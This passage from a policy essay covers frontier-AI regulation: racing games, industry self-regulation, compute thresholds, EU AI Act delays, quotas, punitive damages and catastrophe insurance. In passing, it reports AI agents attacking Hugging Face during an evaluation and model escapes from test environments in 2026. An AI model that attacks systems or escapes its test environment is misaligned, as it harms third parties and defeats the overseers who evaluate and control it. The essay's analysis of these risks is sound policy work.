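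A firm that can see its rival's progress still may not know what the rival will do next. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm thinks its rival may be reckless and never stop. If the two firms trust each other too little, they race until disaster strikes, even if neither is reckless. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race forever. With high trust, two reasonable firms almost always stop, and halving the odds that a rival is reckless cuts the chance of an endless race to roughly a quarter of its previous level.

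Restraint can build that kind of trust when a company gives up something valuable. When OpenAI shelved a finished model, it gave its rivals evidence of restraint that no pledge could have provided. Anthropic's revised policy may have reduced trust, because in it Anthropic said it would continue development in a close race.

### Chemical firms and nuclear operators

Two older American industries tried to regulate themselves after disasters damaged the reputation of every company in them. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded a few years later with Responsible Care, a programme that required members to adopt codes of practice on matters such as pollution and plant safety.

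King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, worked. Large plants had to report their toxic emissions to the government, so the researchers could compare members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They found no evidence that the program had made its members improve faster, and members improved more slowly than non-members. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were also more likely to join, perhaps because they had more to gain from a good reputation.

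Members could benefit from the programme's reputation without following its codes. For most of the period no outsider checked compliance, and the programme had no explicit penalties for non-compliance. The association later required outside certification, but King and Lenox's results predate that change.

Self-regulation worked much better in the nuclear industry. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the utilities that ran American reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how it worked. Teams that included experienced staff from other utilities inspected each plant every year or two and graded it. INPO kept the grades from the public but revealed them at a meeting of the utilities' chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant had to face the others. Poor grades could also raise a utility's insurance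 costs.

Embarrassment was not always enough to make a utility improve. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the utility did not make the changes it wanted. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then put pressure on the utility's board, and the top executives left. The regulator's power to close a plant gave other utilities a strong reason to listen to INPO's inspectors.

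| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects? | Mostly nobody from outside the company | INPO staff and people from other utilities | An auditor the company hires |
| What follows a failure? | No explicit penalty | Shame before other chief executives, higher insurance costs | No set penalty |
| Is there a regulator behind it? | Regulators enforced pollution law, but not the codes | Yes, with the power to close a plant | No federal regulator with the power to stop a release |
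| Do members compete? | Yes | Hardly at all | Yes, intensely |

American reactors became more reliable in the 1980s, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. INPO was not solely responsible, because the regulator had also become stricter after Three Mile Island. A comparison of two industries also can't show which of INPO's advantages mattered most.

The last row of the table is the main reason to doubt that AI companies could copy INPO. In the 1980s most utilities were local monopolies whose prices the states regulated. A utility that closed a reactor for repairs lost money, but its customers couldn't move to another nuclear operator. It could also share everything it learned from an accident without helping a competitor. A frontier AI developer, however, may give away its lead if it lets a rival's engineers inspect its training runs.

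The Accord's outside audits put it ahead of where Responsible Care was in the 1990s. The signatories could move closer to INPO's model by having one body inspect them all by the same standard and show the results to every chief executive. They could do that without a new law, provided the inspectors kept technical secrets confidential and the companies stayed within antitrust law. But only a legislature can give them a regulator with the power to stop a release.

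## Can regulators set good rules while the risk is uncertain?

If a regulator writes a rule before anyone understands the danger, the rule may restrict the wrong thing. If it waits until the danger is clear, the harm may already have happened. Scholars call this Collingridge's dilemma, after David Collingridge's book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) says that nobody can predict a technology's effects until it is in use, and by then the technology may be difficult or impossible to control.

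AI law already has examples of both problems. Compute thresholds show how an early rule can regulate the wrong thing, and the details of a law can come too late, as with the European Union's delayed duties.

### When a stronger model needs less computing power

Some laws cover developers based on how much computing power they use to train a model. California's SB 53 and the proposed FRONTIER Act both set the threshold at 10^26 training operations. A developer can estimate this number before training starts, so the regulator knows whom to watch before the model exists. For years, training compute was also a fair guide to capability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that each GPT model used to be roughly 100 times larger than the one before.

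GPT-5 was an exception to the pattern in 2025. OpenAI probably used less computing power for GPT-5's final training run than for that of the weaker GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. OpenAI had concentrated on post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned from a huge body of text.

Suppose a developer trains one model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and a year later trains a stronger one with 8 × 10^25. A law with a threshold of 10^26 would cover the weaker model but not the stronger one. Legislators could lower the threshold to 5 × 10^25, but then the law would also cover many older and less capable models.

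Regulators could also count the computing power used in experiments. Epoch AI thought that GPT-5's total, including experiments, was likely higher than GPT-4.5's. A law that counted experiments would have correctly ranked GPT-5 above GPT-4.5, but developers would have to decide which experiments belong to which model. Epoch also expected GPT-5's lower training compute to be a temporary reversal, with GPT-6 using more than GPT-4.5. A compute threshold is therefore still a reasonable way to find the companies at the frontier, though it is poor at identifying which of their models is the most dangerous.

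### When the law is ready before the standards

The EU's AI Act puts special duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, separate from its duties for general-purpose models. The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and companies were worried because there weren't enough standards and technical guidelines, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*.

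The Council of the EU approved a postponement on 29 June (CADE, *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*, 2026). The postponement took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, 2026). The duties for stand-alone systems now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned (itcko, *EU AI Omnibus*).

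Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the EU wanted companies to have the standards before they had to meet the requirements. That is sensible, since a company can't easily show that it complies without them. But the duties for stand-alone systems will now begin more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed the Act. For the last 16 months of that time, employers can keep adopting hiring software that the original timetable would have covered.

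The EU passed its law early but still faced the problem of acting late. Legislators agreed on broad duties before the technical work was done, so the duties could not apply until that work was finished.

### Slowing down an unsafe rival

Regulators will often have to act without knowing the risk, so it matters which instruments do the least damage when regulators guess wrong. Han's research group has compared several in its race model. When there are no incentives and unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, safe conduct prevails only if the risk of disaster is above 0.78, although developers would collectively do better by being safe at any risk above 0.33.

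*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) added sanctions. A safe developer that sees its rival skipping safety precautions can slow the rival down, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it. This takes effort, so the safe developer slows down too.

In a race of 100 steps, a safe developer would finish in 100 rounds. A sanction slows both the developer that imposes it and its target by 1 step per round. The unsafe developer moves 1.5 steps in the first round, before it is caught. After that it moves 0.5 steps per round, and the sanctioning developer stops. The unsafe developer needs another 197 rounds to finish, for a total of 198 instead of the 67 it would need without the sanction.

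The unsafe developer still wins, and the developer that sanctioned it gets nothing. But the model's payoffs are per round, and the prize comes so late that it is worth much less per round. The table shows the expected payoffs when the risk of disaster is 0.6. The prize counts as 1 if it takes 100 rounds to win.

| | Rival is safe and sanctions | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is safe and sanctions** | 0.5 | 0 |
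| **Developer is unsafe** | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Without the sanction, the 0.2 would be 0.6. The safe strategy wins out in the model when the payoffs in its row add up to more than those in the unsafe row. Here both rows add up to about 0.5, so 0.6 must be close to the new threshold. In general, the safe strategy wins when

(1 − p)(s/2 + W/r) < 1/2

where p is the risk of disaster, s is the unsafe developer's normal speed, W is the number of steps and r is the number of rounds it needs when sanctioned. Rearranged, this gives

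p > 1 − 1/(s + 2W/r)

With s = 1.5, W = 100 and r = 198, the threshold is about 0.60. (Equation 7 in the paper has 2Wr where this formula has 2W/r. That must be a misprint, because the inequality printed just before it leads to 2W/r, and only 2W/r brings the threshold back to 0.78 when the sanction is zero.)

The table also suggests that sanctions are better at keeping an industry safe than at making it safe. If everyone else is safe and ready to sanction, a developer that cuts corners gets 0.2 instead of 0.5. If everyone else is unsafe, the first developer to become safe gets 0 instead of 0.3.

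### Speeding up a safe one

With a reward, a safe developer helps a safe rival move faster, for example by sharing knowledge or staff. Suppose this help slows the giver by 1.5 units and speeds up the receiver by 3. Two developers that help each other both move at 1 + 3 − 1.5 = 2.5, which is faster than an unsafe developer. Each can expect 1.25, and the threshold falls to about 0.44.

| Incentive | Speed lost by the developer that uses it | Effect on the rival's speed | Risk above which the safe strategy wins |
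|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.78 |
| Sanction | 1 | −1 | 0.60 |
| Sanction | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.33 |
| Sanction | 0.3 | −1 | Wins at any risk |
| Reward | 1 | +1 | 0.78 |
| Reward | 1.5 | +3 | 0.44 |

The figures 0.44 and 0.60 do not show that rewards are stronger than sanctions, because the reward in that comparison gives the recipient twice what the giver loses. A reward that gives only as much as the giver loses has no effect, whereas a sanction works even if it hurts both sides equally.

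The thresholds also come from comparing only two strategies at a time. A safe developer that accepts help and gives none does better than one that helps, so helpers stay rare. Sanctions have a milder version of this problem, because safe developers that never sanction do as well as sanctioners until unsafe developers return. When Han and colleagues simulated all the strategies together, sanctions usually reduced unsafe conduct in the dilemma zone more than rewards did. The exceptions were rewards that set the giver back a lot but helped the recipient much more, such as the one in the table.

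But sanctions can do damage when the risk is low. If a sanction slows its user by only 0.3, the safe developer continues at a speed of 0.7 while the unsafe one drops to 0.5, so the safe developer wins the race even if there is no risk. At a risk of 0.1, two unsafe developers could expect about 0.68 each, compared with 0.5 for two safe ones, so the sanction reduces what developers could have had by about a quarter. Rewards don't have this effect in the model, because unsafe conduct still prevails where the risk is low.

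Han and colleagues therefore consider rewards the safer choice when nobody knows the risk. They would reserve strong sanctions for technologies known early on to be dangerous, such as new aircraft and medical products.

### Pledges that are voluntary until you sign

The 2021 paper on voluntary commitments looks for a rule that works even when the risk is unknown. Before the race, two developers can agree to develop safely, but the agreement holds only if both sign. A developer that signs and then breaks the agreement is slowed down as punishment, while one that openly refuses to sign can go as fast as it likes.

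In the model, a developer that is willing to sign cuts corners too if its rival refuses, so refusing never brings an easy win over a careful rival. At a risk of 0.6, a developer that refuses can expect 0.3 against a rival that responds this way, while two that sign and keep their word get 0.5 each.

Ignoring the small cost of making an agreement, signing a pledge is better for developers than refusing whenever two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones, which is true at any risk above 0.33. Below that, developers do better by staying out and moving fast, and nobody punishes them for it. This is why Han and colleagues say that pledges avoid over-regulation. Developers choose whether to sign, so nobody has to estimate the risk and then set a penalty to match.

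Some developers in the simulations still signed agreements and then broke them when punishment harmed the punisher as much as the cheat. Han and colleagues got similar results when an outside institution, such as the EU or the United Nations, did the punishing.

The White House Accord has only half of this design, because companies were free to join but nothing in it punishes a signatory that breaks its word. The exit clauses in some safety frameworks resemble the other half, since they let a developer relax its safeguards when a rival is less careful. In the model, the threat of relaxed safeguards makes a rival sign, but in reality it also means that one refusal can leave two developers neglecting safety.

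### Would these results hold for real regulation?

In most of these simulations, rivals punish and reward each other, but real companies would be poorly suited to this role. Antitrust law limits how far they can act together against a competitor. They might also attack a careful rival and call it a sanction, a possibility that Han and colleagues mention but do not model.

A government agency can punish an unsafe developer without slowing down a safe one. If it could reliably take 1 unit of speed from every unsafe developer, the unsafe developers would all move at 0.5 and safe conduct would win at any level of risk. State sanctions could therefore be stronger than those in the table, and more likely to stop useful work if the danger turned out to be small. But the agency would first have to find the unsafe developers, whereas in the model everyone can see after each round who cut corners.

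In *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, Han (2022) points out another simplification, treating developers as either always safe or always unsafe. A real developer might test thoroughly for biological dangers but hardly at all for escapes.

The most serious omission is harm to outsiders. If that harm is ten times the developer's own loss, the 0.33 threshold falls to about 0.03. At a risk of 0.1, each unsafe developer has an expected payoff of 0.68 but causes outsiders an expected loss of 0.75. The strong sanction that seemed to waste a quarter of the developers' payoff would then prevent a net loss.

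Pledges also look worse. Developers decide whether to sign based on their own payoffs, so between 0.03 and 0.33 they would refuse and race unpunished, and most of the harm would fall on people who had no say. Rewards would also leave unsafe conduct in place over much of that range, so they would no longer be the safer choice.

Another problem is that developers in these models can learn by repeatedly copying whoever does better, but they would learn too late from a catastrophe that happens once.

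### Waiting for good news

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) considers how fast a society should adopt a technology that might turn out to be disastrous. The model covers the use of AI across an economy, not a race to build it. Each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If a disaster reveals that the new technology is harmful, some of the sectors that have switched can't go back.

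Time without a disaster is evidence that there won't be one. In one example, a technology initially has a 20% chance of being disastrous, and if it is, the disaster comes after 20 years on average. After 20 years without one, the chance has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. It therefore makes sense to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later.

The example also assumes that half of the sectors that have switched would be unable to switch back after a disaster, and that the damage would be between one and five times what each sector produces. The best plan takes about 40 years to reach every sector if the new technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

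In the model, a better technology should spread more slowly, both because the damage grows with the technology's capabilities and because, when output grows quickly, most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a few years' delay gives up relatively little of it. By the model's formula, the better technology would enter its first sectors sooner, after about nine years instead of 18, but would take much longer to reach the most dangerous ones.

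Companies left to themselves switch too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax could correct this if it varied by sector. In the slower-growth example, the right initial tax would be about 21% of output in a sector where the damage would be twice its output, and about 99%, which is close to a ban, where the damage would be five times its output. These figures use the paper's illustrative value for the share of the damage that companies bear.

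A government that can't set a separate tax for every sector could keep the technology out of the most dangerous ones until a certain date and leave the others alone. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a regulatory sandbox and show that a well-chosen one is better than no regulation. Their example of a dangerous sector is social media, where disinformation could be profitable for the platforms but disastrous for democracy. A sandbox would make those platforms wait longer than companies in safer sectors, which a uniform tax would not do.

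The 40 and 60 years are illustrations, and Acemoglu and Lensman admit that the true values of their parameters are hugely uncertain. They also assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate no matter how few sectors use the technology. The economist Joshua Gans (2024) replied with a model in which, as *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) describes it, people learn only by using the technology. If he is right, people can't learn about a technology's dangers while it is kept out of use, so waiting is much less valuable.

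Gans also warns that uncertainty about the law can discourage innovation. He cites a finding that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after courts seemed likely to extend product liability to them.

AI probably fits both views in part. Researchers can study a model's behavior in a laboratory without releasing it, but they can't learn there how a million customers will misuse it.

### A limit that doesn't depend on the developer's word

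Acemoglu and Lensman assume the government knows how quickly it will learn about the risk. Koh and Sanguanmoo drop that assumption. In their model, a developer privately learns about a technology's dangers while developing it, and the regulator doesn't know what, if anything, the developer will learn. They look for the rule that gives the regulator the best result in the worst case.

Suppose another stage of development would earn a company $10 billion if the technology is safe, but would cost the company $20 billion and everyone else $180 billion if it is harmful. The company will go ahead if it thinks the chance of harm is below 33%. A regulator that counts everybody's losses would allow this only if the chance were below about 5%. A company that privately estimates 15% will therefore want to continue, and it has no reason to tell the regulator its true estimate.

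Koh and Sanguanmoo call this weak optimism, and it can grow without anyone being careless. If a technology's harms are rare and very large, each stage that passes without a disaster makes the company more confident, though perhaps never confident enough for the regulator. They show that under a steady tax on development, the company can continue for so long that the regulator's losses have no limit.

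The proposed solution combines a fixed fee with a hard quota. The developer pays the fee to take part and may then develop the technology up to the quota without further tax. Before the quota, the regulator can let the developer decide when to stop, because the developer always wants at least as much development as the regulator does, so any news bad enough to make the developer stop would also make the regulator want it to stop. A tax on each stage could make the developer stop too soon. At the quota, the developer has to stop, however confident it says it is.

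This will sometimes hold back a safe technology. The regulator can't make an exception for developers with good evidence, because those with weak evidence would claim to have good evidence too.

This advice is much stricter than that of Han's group, which also starts from ignorance of the risk, mainly, it seems, because the two differ on who gets hurt. Han and colleagues worry about penalties that stop developers from taking risks that are mostly their own. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the developer wants to go further than the regulator would like, for instance because others would bear some of the harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo's assumption is more realistic for an AI model that could help someone black out a city.

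But a quota needs a unit, and Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest the number of operations used in training as one possibility. That raises the problem with GPT-5 again. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given capability, the regulator would have to halve the quota to keep the same limit on capability. A quota on measured capabilities would avoid this, but someone would have to test for them during training.

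In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) recommend that the regulator first decide whether a system can be released at once or should go into a sandbox, a limited test. After the test, the regulator either allows the release or withdraws the system. They find that taxes alone can't achieve the best outcome, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't see what each believes.

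A trial works best for harms that show up on a small scale first, such as bad medical advice. It is less useful against a danger that arises during testing. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, months before any decision about releasing the research model that most of them ran on.

Koh and Sanguanmoo find that a regulator should raise or lower its initial quota as it learns more, but only in response to its own evidence, never to the developer's growing confidence. For frontier AI, that means the regulator needs staff or independent verifiers who can test models themselves, because it has no safe basis for raising the quota if everything it knows comes from the developer.

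## Can liability and insurance reach catastrophic harm?

A court can measure harm after it happens, unlike a regulator that sets a limit in advance. But damages deter a developer only up to the amount it can pay, and the worst harms from AI could cost far more than any company owns.

Suppose a safeguard costs $2 billion and lowers the chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. It prevents $5 billion of expected harm, so it is worth buying. But a developer worth $500 billion can't lose more than $500 billion, whatever a court orders. The safeguard is worth only 0.1% of $500 billion, or $0.5 billion, to the developer's owners, so they don't buy it.

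This is the judgment-proof problem, and it gets worse as the harm grows. If the catastrophe would cost $50 trillion, the safeguard would prevent $50 billion of expected harm but still be worth only $0.5 billion to the developer. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, imagines an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, so the company would have no financial reason to care whether the death toll might be even higher.

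In principle, insurance could close the gap. If the developer had to hold $2 trillion of cover at a premium that matched its risk, the safeguard would cut the premium by 0.1% of $2 trillion. That is $2 billion, exactly what the safeguard costs. (The developer's own $500 billion would be at stake too, so $1.5 trillion of cover would be just enough.)

Nobody sells that much cover. Trout estimates that any one company can buy at most about $20 billion. At that level, the safeguard would lower the premium by $20 million, a hundredth of what the safeguard costs. American property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion, which has to back every policy they sell, including those for hurricanes and car crashes.

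### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for compensation. He proposes that courts charge developers for this risk before a disaster happens. When a smaller accident shows that a developer was running such a risk, the court would add punitive damages to the victims' compensation. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, developers should then expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

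Suppose the safeguard repairs a flaw that has a 0.1% chance of causing the $5 trillion catastrophe and a 5% chance of causing a smaller accident, in which AI agents shut down a hospital's computers and do $100 million of damage. The developer could pay only $500 billion of the catastrophe's cost. The remaining $4.5 trillion, multiplied by the 0.1% chance, is an expected cost of $4.5 billion that the developer would not bear. If the court adds $90 billion to the damages for the hospital accident, the developer has a 5% chance of paying it, which is also an expected cost of $4.5 billion. Together with the $500 million it already expected to pay for the catastrophe, this makes the safeguard worth about $5 billion to the developer, so the developer buys it.

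An award of that size would be 900 times the damage. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards that far exceed nine times the compensation would be constitutional. A court setting such an award would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, just as a regulator would.

The developer might also find a cheaper way to avoid the punitive damages. For $50 million, it could perhaps stop its agents from shutting down hospitals without fixing the underlying flaw, leaving the catastrophe no less likely. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that liability could push companies to eliminate these warning shots and do little about the larger danger. He would therefore base the award largely on how much preventing that kind of accident also reduces the catastrophic risk.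 That is a sensible correction, but the court would have to estimate that reduction as well.

The method also works only if warning shots are fairly common. If the chance of the hospital accident were below 0.9%, the punitive damages would have to exceed $500 billion, which the developer couldn't pay either. Weil acknowledges in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that liability has trouble with dangers that are unlikely to give any warning. He also doesn't think courts could or should make a lab pay for the harm that follows if its progress pushes the leading labs to move faster and take less care.

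### Compulsory insurance, pools and state backing

Weil's proposal now combines punitive damages with strict liability and compulsory insurance that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026). Comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), which the Institute for Law & AI published, warned that insurance probably won't work without liability. If nobody can sue the developer, its liability insurer has nothing to pay and no reason to charge more for a dangerous model.

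A mandate would reach careless developers too, but it can't require more cover than anyone will sell, so other proposals look for more money.

One source is the industry itself. Suppose five developers, each worth $500 billion, had to pay jointly for any catastrophe that one of them caused. A $5 trillion disaster would ruin all five. The safeguard would be worth $0.5 billion to each developer, including the one that needed it, or $2.5 billion to the group. They could split the $2 billion cost and come out ahead, provided they knew about the danger and could agree on who should pay.

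The experience of nuclear operators suggests that this agreement may not come in time. Since 1975, American operators have had to share the cost of a major accident at any one plant, but they pay only after it happens. Trout points out that they didn't set up their inspection body, INPO, until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

Only a government could credibly promise to cover trillions of dollars in losses. Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that the state act as insurer of last resort and charge each developer a premium based on its risk. With $2 trillion of state cover, the safeguard in the example would pay for itself, but only if officials could tell that it had lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Trout expects such estimates to be costly and the agency to know less than the companies it insures.

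Governments have struggled to price risk even in areas where they had more experience than they do with AI. The American programmes for nuclear accidents and terrorism charged roughly flat rates. If a state AI insurer also did so, a developer would pay the same premium with or without a safeguard.

### What Trout thinks insurers can correct

Trout's paper is the most thorough case for using insurance to govern frontier AI. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, though he says it didn't fund the research. He also argued for insurance in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, which he wrote with AIUC's founders, Dattani and Kvist. Some of his conclusions don't obviously help his employer. For example, he sees little reason for government to step in where insurers already cover everyday AI errors.

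In 2024 Trout thought the main problem was that developers could be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they owe. He changed his mind after comparing developers' finances with the $20 billion that insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay that much, while many startups probably couldn't. He was unsure about OpenAI, then valued at $300 billion. By September 2026, OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Reuters in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation*. Trout's finding applies only to losses of up to $20 billion, and all of these companies would be judgment-proof against a $5 trillion loss.

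Trout thinks competition distorts safety decisions more. A startup that is losing money may worry more about falling behind and losing its investors than about an unlikely lawsuit. Safety research costs a lot at the start, and rivals can copy the results. The company that releases the most powerful system first may also be the one that most underestimates its danger. If developers expect the government to rescue an industry it considers vital, they have less reason to prevent a disaster.

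A fair premium, like liability, would leave the reward for being first unchanged. But Trout argues that an insurer doesn't care which of its customers wins the race, so it could require the same minimum safeguards from all of them and pay for research that no single developer wants to fund. He expects this to ensure a minimum level of safety, though not the ideal level.

Whether the insurer's efforts outweigh moral hazard depends on the kind of risk. When claims are small and frequent, an insurer can start with a rough price and correct it as losses come in. It can't do that with a disaster that might ruin it, so it has more reason to study the danger first. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. In studies of pollution insurance, cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes made companies less careful, while cover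 for major spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced the harm.

In a mutual insurer, the policyholders own the company, so they keep the savings from having fewer accidents. A specialised insurer with no competitors can also keep the benefit of its safety research. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout expected insurers to pool their capacity for AI catastrophes anyway, because none could cover them alone. Under negligence rules, however, courts compare a developer with common practice, so a monopoly insurer may prefer to keep that practice undemanding. This is one reason Trout favours strict liability.

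### A narrow mandate

Trout opposes a broad insurance mandate that would cover many companies and many kinds of harm up to about $100 million each. Insurers would exclude catastrophes, and the largest developers would satisfy the law through captives, which are insurance companies they own.

He would instead require only the few frontier developers to buy insurance, and only against named catastrophes. Each would need at least about $2 billion in cover from a financially strong insurer. The policy couldn't exclude attacks on critical infrastructure or harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cover from a captive insurer, which is owned by the company it insures, wouldn't count.

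The ordinary market would probably not supply this cover. Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for a premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, so $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million. He expects them to refuse to cover much more than $500 million. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual insurer. If they didn't, it would make insurers set up a joint pool, which would probably charge more.

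At $2 billion of cover, the safeguard in the example would save the insurer an expected $2 million, a thousandth of its cost, so the premium would give the developer almost no reason to buy it. The insurer could still refuse cover until the developer installed the safeguard, and without cover the developer couldn't operate legally. That would make the insurer a private regulator much like those Hadfield and Clark propose. But with only $2 million to gain, it would have little financial reason to insist. A mutual insurer would also belong to the companies that would have to pay for the safeguard.

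The plan is more promising for cheaper measures, such as secure test environments, which could have prevented some of the escapes of 2026. Trout also hopes that preventing insurable disasters will make uninsurable ones less likely. Weil's proposal for punitive damages depends on a similar link.

### The case against insurers as regulators

The strongest opposition comes from people who have studied cyber insurance. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that making developers liable for all the harm their systems cause may not be the best way to make AI safer. They think insurers would find it very hard to judge a particular developer's risk. Cyber insurers rely heavily on easily checked facts, such as a customer's size and industry, so a company with better defences may not pay much less for cover.

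An insurer can also reduce its payouts without reducing harm. Schwarcz and Wolff found that cyber insurers hire lawyers who help companies conceal damaging information about a breach. This could be especially harmful in frontier AI, because other developers need to learn from each accident.

Trout replies that even crudely priced insurance would make a developer pay more as it expanded, which might slow releases that competition has rushed. Insurers can also require specific protections as a condition of cover. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' caution in the 2010s with helping to make multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password, a standard precaution. That example is encouraging, but multi-factor authentication was cheap, and insurers could easily check whether a customer used it. Nobody has an equally simple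 way to check whether a model will stay under human control.

Abraham and Schwarcz (2022) raise a broader objection in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*. According to Trout, they argue that an insurer that pays to make its customers safer may lose them to a competitor who can charge less because the work is already done, or the customers might even stop buying insurance. Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialised insurers can do better, so their criticism counts more against an open market in AI insurance than against Trout's single mutual.

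California has moved away from liability for now. The vetoed SB 1047 would have made some AI companies liable for harm their models caused, but SB 53 relies on disclosure. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) noted this change in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, a few days after Governor Newsom signed SB 53.

### Nuclear power, terrorism and cyberattacks

Insurers have covered possible catastrophes before, usually with government backing. American utilities wouldn't build nuclear plants without affordable insurance, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The act required plant operators to carry insurance and directed claims to those operators. Insurers pooled funds to offer $60 million of cover, and the government promised another $500 million. Congress later replaced most of the government's promise with a requirement that operators share the cost.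 A large plant now carries $500 million of insurance, and if an accident caused more damage than that, all the operators together would contribute roughly $16 billion.

Nuclear insurers were good at judging the risk. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in every 400 years of operating a reactor, while a government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000 years. In 1992, researchers compared both estimates with actual events and found that the insurers' was closer. The insurers also inspect plants and charge riskier ones more. But inspections and premiums did not prevent the industry's worst American accident, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, which was insured at the time.

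Terrorism shows what happens when insurers overlook a danger. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, most American commercial policies covered it at no extra charge. The attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion. Insurers then excluded terrorism or charged far more for it, and the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold. Congress responded by passing the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. Under the Act as renewed in 2019, the government would pay 80% of an insurer's losses from a certified terrorist attack above a deductible, until the total for all insurers reached $100 billion in a year. The government has never certified an attack, so it hasn't had to pay. Even so, Trout cites evidence that the promise of support has made American insurers less careful than those in other developed countries.

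Cyber insurance has been profitable, partly because insurers limit what they cover. In 2017 the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion worldwide, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums that year. Most of their policies have low limits or exclude various kinds of catastrophe. One 2023 estimate put insured American losses from a once-in-250-years cyber disaster at $30 billion, while a scenario from the same year put the damage to the American economy at $1.1 trillion over five years. The two figures describe different events, but they suggest insurers would pay for only a small part of the harm.

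| | Private cover | Government's share | What insurers do about the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents | $500 million for a large plant, then about $16 billion from all operators | Large at first, mostly replaced by the operators' pool | Inspect plants and charge riskier ones more |
| Terrorism | Depends on the policy | 80% above a deductible, up to the programme's limit | Model attacks and vary prices by sector |
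| Cyberattacks | Usually low limits, with catastrophes often excluded | No dedicated federal programme | Require basic protections; price mainly by size and industry |

Trout concludes that insurers can price a danger they have recognised, even with little data, but do badly with dangers they haven't thought of. By that test, some AI catastrophes are insurable in principle, since developers already name them in their safety frameworks. The nuclear and terrorism cases also suggest that insurers will want a legal limit on what they owe, and victims or taxpayers would bear any losses above it.

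### What AI developers can insure in late 2026

Many older insurance policies don't mention AI. American courts tend to read an unclear policy in the customer's favour, so these policies may cover everyday errors such as bad advice from a chatbot. Insurers have been removing that protection. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, says insurance is now regulating AI "by withdrawal". It cites an April report by The Information that state insurance commissioners have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies.

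Other insurers see AI as a new market. The startups AIUC, Armilla, Testudo and AiShelter specialise in AI cover, and the established insurers Chubb and Munich Re also offer it. When Trout reviewed these products in 2025, they covered only small and medium-sized accidents that harm customers.

Catastrophes are harder to insure. Trout considers it nearly certain that existing policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. A blackout is a failure of critical infrastructure, so the developer in the release decision would probably have no cover for the danger its staff had found. Its insurer would have no financial reason to ask about that test result.

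When insurers stop covering AI risks, some companies may become more cautious. A bank, for example, may not use an AI agent that it can't insure. But a frontier developer with plenty of money can release its model without insurance.

### Harms that nobody can compensate

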